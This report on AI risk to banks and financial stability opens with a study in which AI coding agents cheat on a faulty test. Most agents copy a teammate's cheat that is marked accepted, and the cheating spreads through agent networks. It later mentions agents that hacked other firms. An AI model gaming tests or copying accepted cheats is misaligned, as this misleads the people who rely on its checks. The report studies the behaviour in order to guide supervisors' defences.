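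Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated.

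Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see its six neighbours' previous code. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share three rounds later was 12% instead of 30%.

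A problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt the agents around it, so the 44% and 2% figures alone do not prove that neighbours caused the cheating. Better evidence comes from the experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Agents copied it much more often when the record labelled it as accepted.

For a bank, the risk is greatest where its own agents read one another's work. If one agent gets a bad fix to a script past an automatic check, others may find it in the shared code and repeat it. Banks' agents don't normally read the work of agents at other banks, so the study is weak evidence that cheating would spread through the banking system. A vendor could link agents at different banks by keeping one library of past solutions for all its customers.

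The experiments also differ from real work. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the networks used only one model. None of the 3,055 network agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It is still unknown how often a first cheat occurs among agents at work and how far it then spreads.

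Even so, validators should test a bank's agents with the kind of shared record the agents will use at work. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when tested alone, but 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. The bank should also mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, because warnings worked much better when a cheat hadn't been marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one marked as accepted.

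### What supervisors said in 2026

Central bankers discussed AI throughout their annual conference in Portugal in July and broadly agreed that it could create problems they could not yet imagine, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). By October, US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

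In November the ECB warned in its *Financial Stability Review* about "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". A feature in the same issue, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. A fault in a shared model could therefore cause wrong refunds at one bank and bad loans at another, and neither bank would have reason to connect the two problems.

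Much of the official concern was about cyberattacks, since one attack on widely used software can work at many banks. In August, the EU's three financial authorities called for stronger controls (Cyprus Mail, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*, 2026). *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls in December for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on big technology companies' poor patching of their software.

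These are mostly warnings about what could happen. The available figures show how much financial firms depend on suppliers. A UK survey found outside companies' AI in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

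### Reaching a supplier through its bank customers

US agencies have the oldest powers over suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a supplier does certain work for a bank, the bank's federal supervisor may regulate and examine that work as if the bank did it on its own premises. The Act covers bookkeeping, preparing statements and similar work, so it would plausibly cover the work of a model that checks ledgers and issues refunds. The bank must notify its supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

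This kind of access can be awkward to use at a large technology company. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia in 2019, they could read some documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away. The agencies do not appear to have announced any examination of an AI developer under the Act.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators may then set rules for the supplier, investigate it and order it to act. They can also restrict its business with financial firms if it breaks the rules. The first four designations took effect in July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three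 more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the total reached nine in November. Oversight covers only specific systemic services that each company provides.

Under DORA, the three EU financial authorities designate suppliers based on their systemic importance, their role in essential financial activities and how easily customers could replace them. A lead overseer can then demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). A supplier that won't cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It may refuse to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. DORA also requires a designated supplier from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there if it wants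 to keep its financial customers. Even so, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU control over US cloud companies could be limited.

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects suppliers? | Bank agencies | The Treasury | The three EU financial authorities |
| What can officials do? | Examine and regulate work done for banks | Set rules, investigate and give orders | Inspect, recommend and penalise non-cooperation |
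| Designated suppliers | No designation needed | 9 | 19 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | Not applicable | None | None |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also train AI models, and their clouds give banks access to other developers' models. But neither list includes a specialist developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the EU's criteria in future, Business Quarter reports. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, though there is no timetable. They are probably interested partly because a single overseer's inspection could provide information that hundreds of banks now request separately.

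### What these powers miss

Suppose a developer earns 5% of its revenue from financial firms. A bank supervisor could ask how the developer keeps those firms' agents running and how quickly it reports faults. The supervisor would have little basis for asking about the other 95% of its business, or about agents it uses in its own research. If a serious fault in the developer's model appeared in a hospital's agent, financial supervisors might never hear of it.

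Supplier regimes also focus on disruption, such as a cloud outage, which is easy to notice. A faulty model can answer every request on time and still send money to the wrong people. DORA covers the integrity of data as well as the availability of services, so an overseer could ask about such faults, but a test for them would be harder to write than a test for an outage.

If a bank downloads a model's published weights and runs them on its own computers, there may be no service contract through which to reach the developer.

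A financial overseer's narrow powers can still have wide effects, because a developer persuaded to fix a fault for banks will probably fix it in the one model that everybody uses. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, which has broader powers to inspect models, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, although lawyers contest the AI Act's reach. It would help if the AI Office and the financial overseers could share what they find. The EU financial authorities signed a cooperation agreement of this kind with their UK counterparts in January.

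### Systemic banks and systemic models

The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, substitutability (how hard it would be to replace its services), complexity and cross-border activity. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for a worldwide sample. For example, a bank with shares of 3%, 2%, 4%, 1% and 2.5% would average 2.5%, and would have to keep its capital ratio 1.5 percentage points higher. Substitutability can matter even at a smaller bank. Bank of New York Mellon is far smaller than JPMorgan, but many other firms rely on it to hold and settle their securities.

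The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, presuming that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, taking into account their capabilities and how many businesses use them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* treats this classification as the closest existing equivalent to the bank category and proposes another category, the Systemically Important AI Institution.

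| | Systemically important bank | AI Act model with systemic risk | Mehta's proposed tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials designate | A banking group | A model | A developer |
| Main test | Five scores for its place in the system | Capability, presumed from training computation | Capability, share of computing power, and use in other firms' systems |
| The danger | The bank fails | The model does harm on a large scale | The developer fails or someone compromises it |
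| Extra duties | More capital and a living will | Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents and security | Larger safety buffers |

A financially sound developer's model could still do systemic harm, so it makes sense for the AI Act to consider capability. But training computation does not measure how many payment systems depend on a model. A new model with no customers could exceed the Act's computation threshold while an older one used by 400 firms falls below it. Counting business users helps, but the count gives a firm that uses a model to draft emails the same weight as one that lets it send money.

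Mehta's tier is closer to the bank test because it is based on the whole developer and how far other firms have built its models into their systems. The tier has no scoring formula yet, and one would be hard to write because a "capability footprint" has no unit like the dollars used to measure banks' shares of lending or payments.

US officials could not simply use their existing designation power, because the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, can designate a nonbank company only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from finance. The council's decisions have also been hard to sustain. The insurer MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016. According to Mehta's paper, the council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed reversing part of that change in 2026.

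Designation could also create moral hazard, as it can among lenders to very large banks. Customers might treat a designated AI developer as officially approved and depend on it more.

### Controls that tighten when progress speeds up

Some bank capital requirements change with conditions in the whole economy. Regulators can raise the countercyclical capital buffer when lending grows unusually fast, then release it when losses arrive so that banks can keep lending. The Basel Committee's guide compares the ratio of credit to national income with its long-run trend. When the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points:

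suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25%. National regulators can depart from this guide. The Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero in March 2020 as the pandemic began.

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index as a counterpart to the credit gap. It would measure how fast the combined risk scores of the most important developers' models had been rising, how much agents had improved on standard tests, and whether any declared danger threshold had been crossed. Safety requirements would tighten in a surge and relax in calmer periods. Officials would decide by how much, but would have to explain their decision publicly.

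The combined scores could miss a surge because Mehta's scales are relative. If every developer doubled its agents' autonomy in the same quarter, the autonomy ratings would not change and the combined score would reflect only the growth in training computation, though the other two inputs might show the surge.

Averages over past months also react slowly. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles, a six-month average rises by only 50% after three months. Mehta accepts some delay because gradual changes give developers less reason to rush past a threshold or hide their progress. The index would also need figures that developers now keep secret, such as the internal data behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

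The reason for releasing the AI version of the buffer would also be different. A bank can use the money in its released buffer to absorb losses, whereas an AI developer can't use last year's testing hours to repair the damage from an accident. Mehta's controls could slow a race between developers, but they would not build up a reserve to draw on after an accident.

### A substitute for interbank exposure data

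Bank supervisors can trace how one failure might cause another because they collect data on who has lent to whom. If bank A owes bank B $3 billion and B has $2 billion of capital, A's default could bring down B. The supervisor can then look at whom B owes.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests tracking AI developers' shared base models, overlapping training data, common cloud companies and tools, and staff who move between companies. An official coordinator would look for patterns across developers, such as one type of attack working against two of them in the same reporting period. Mehta concedes that it took decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure the links between banks, and that equivalent measurements for AI do not yet exist.

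For banks that use agents, supervisors could start with records they already have. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, and the EU authorities used these registers to choose the 19 critical suppliers. They could add the model behind each service and the authority that the bank gives it:

| Bank | Company it pays | Underlying model | Most its agents can send in an hour |
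|---|---|---|---|
| A | A cloud company | Model X | $20,000 |
| B | A software vendor | Model X | $50,000 |
| C | Another cloud company | Model Y | $20,000 |
| D | The developer of X | Model X | $10,000 |

A fault in Model X would affect three of the four banks and expose $80,000 of the $100,000 that the four banks' agents can send in an hour, even though each bank pays a different company. The register would need an update whenever a vendor changed its model, and other columns for harm that has no dollar figure, such as access to customers' records.

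A supervisor also needs to know whether the models fail on the same cases. Suppose it runs 10,000 past complaints through X and Y, and each model gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about one complaint. If both are wrong on 60, switching from X to Y in an emergency would fix only 40 of X's 100 errors. The supervisor could make this comparison without an explanation of how either model works, and could repeat it after each update. But the result holds only for complaints like those in the sample. For open-ended work, where nobody can list the tasks to compare, a cautious supervisor would assume that the two models will fail on the same tasks.
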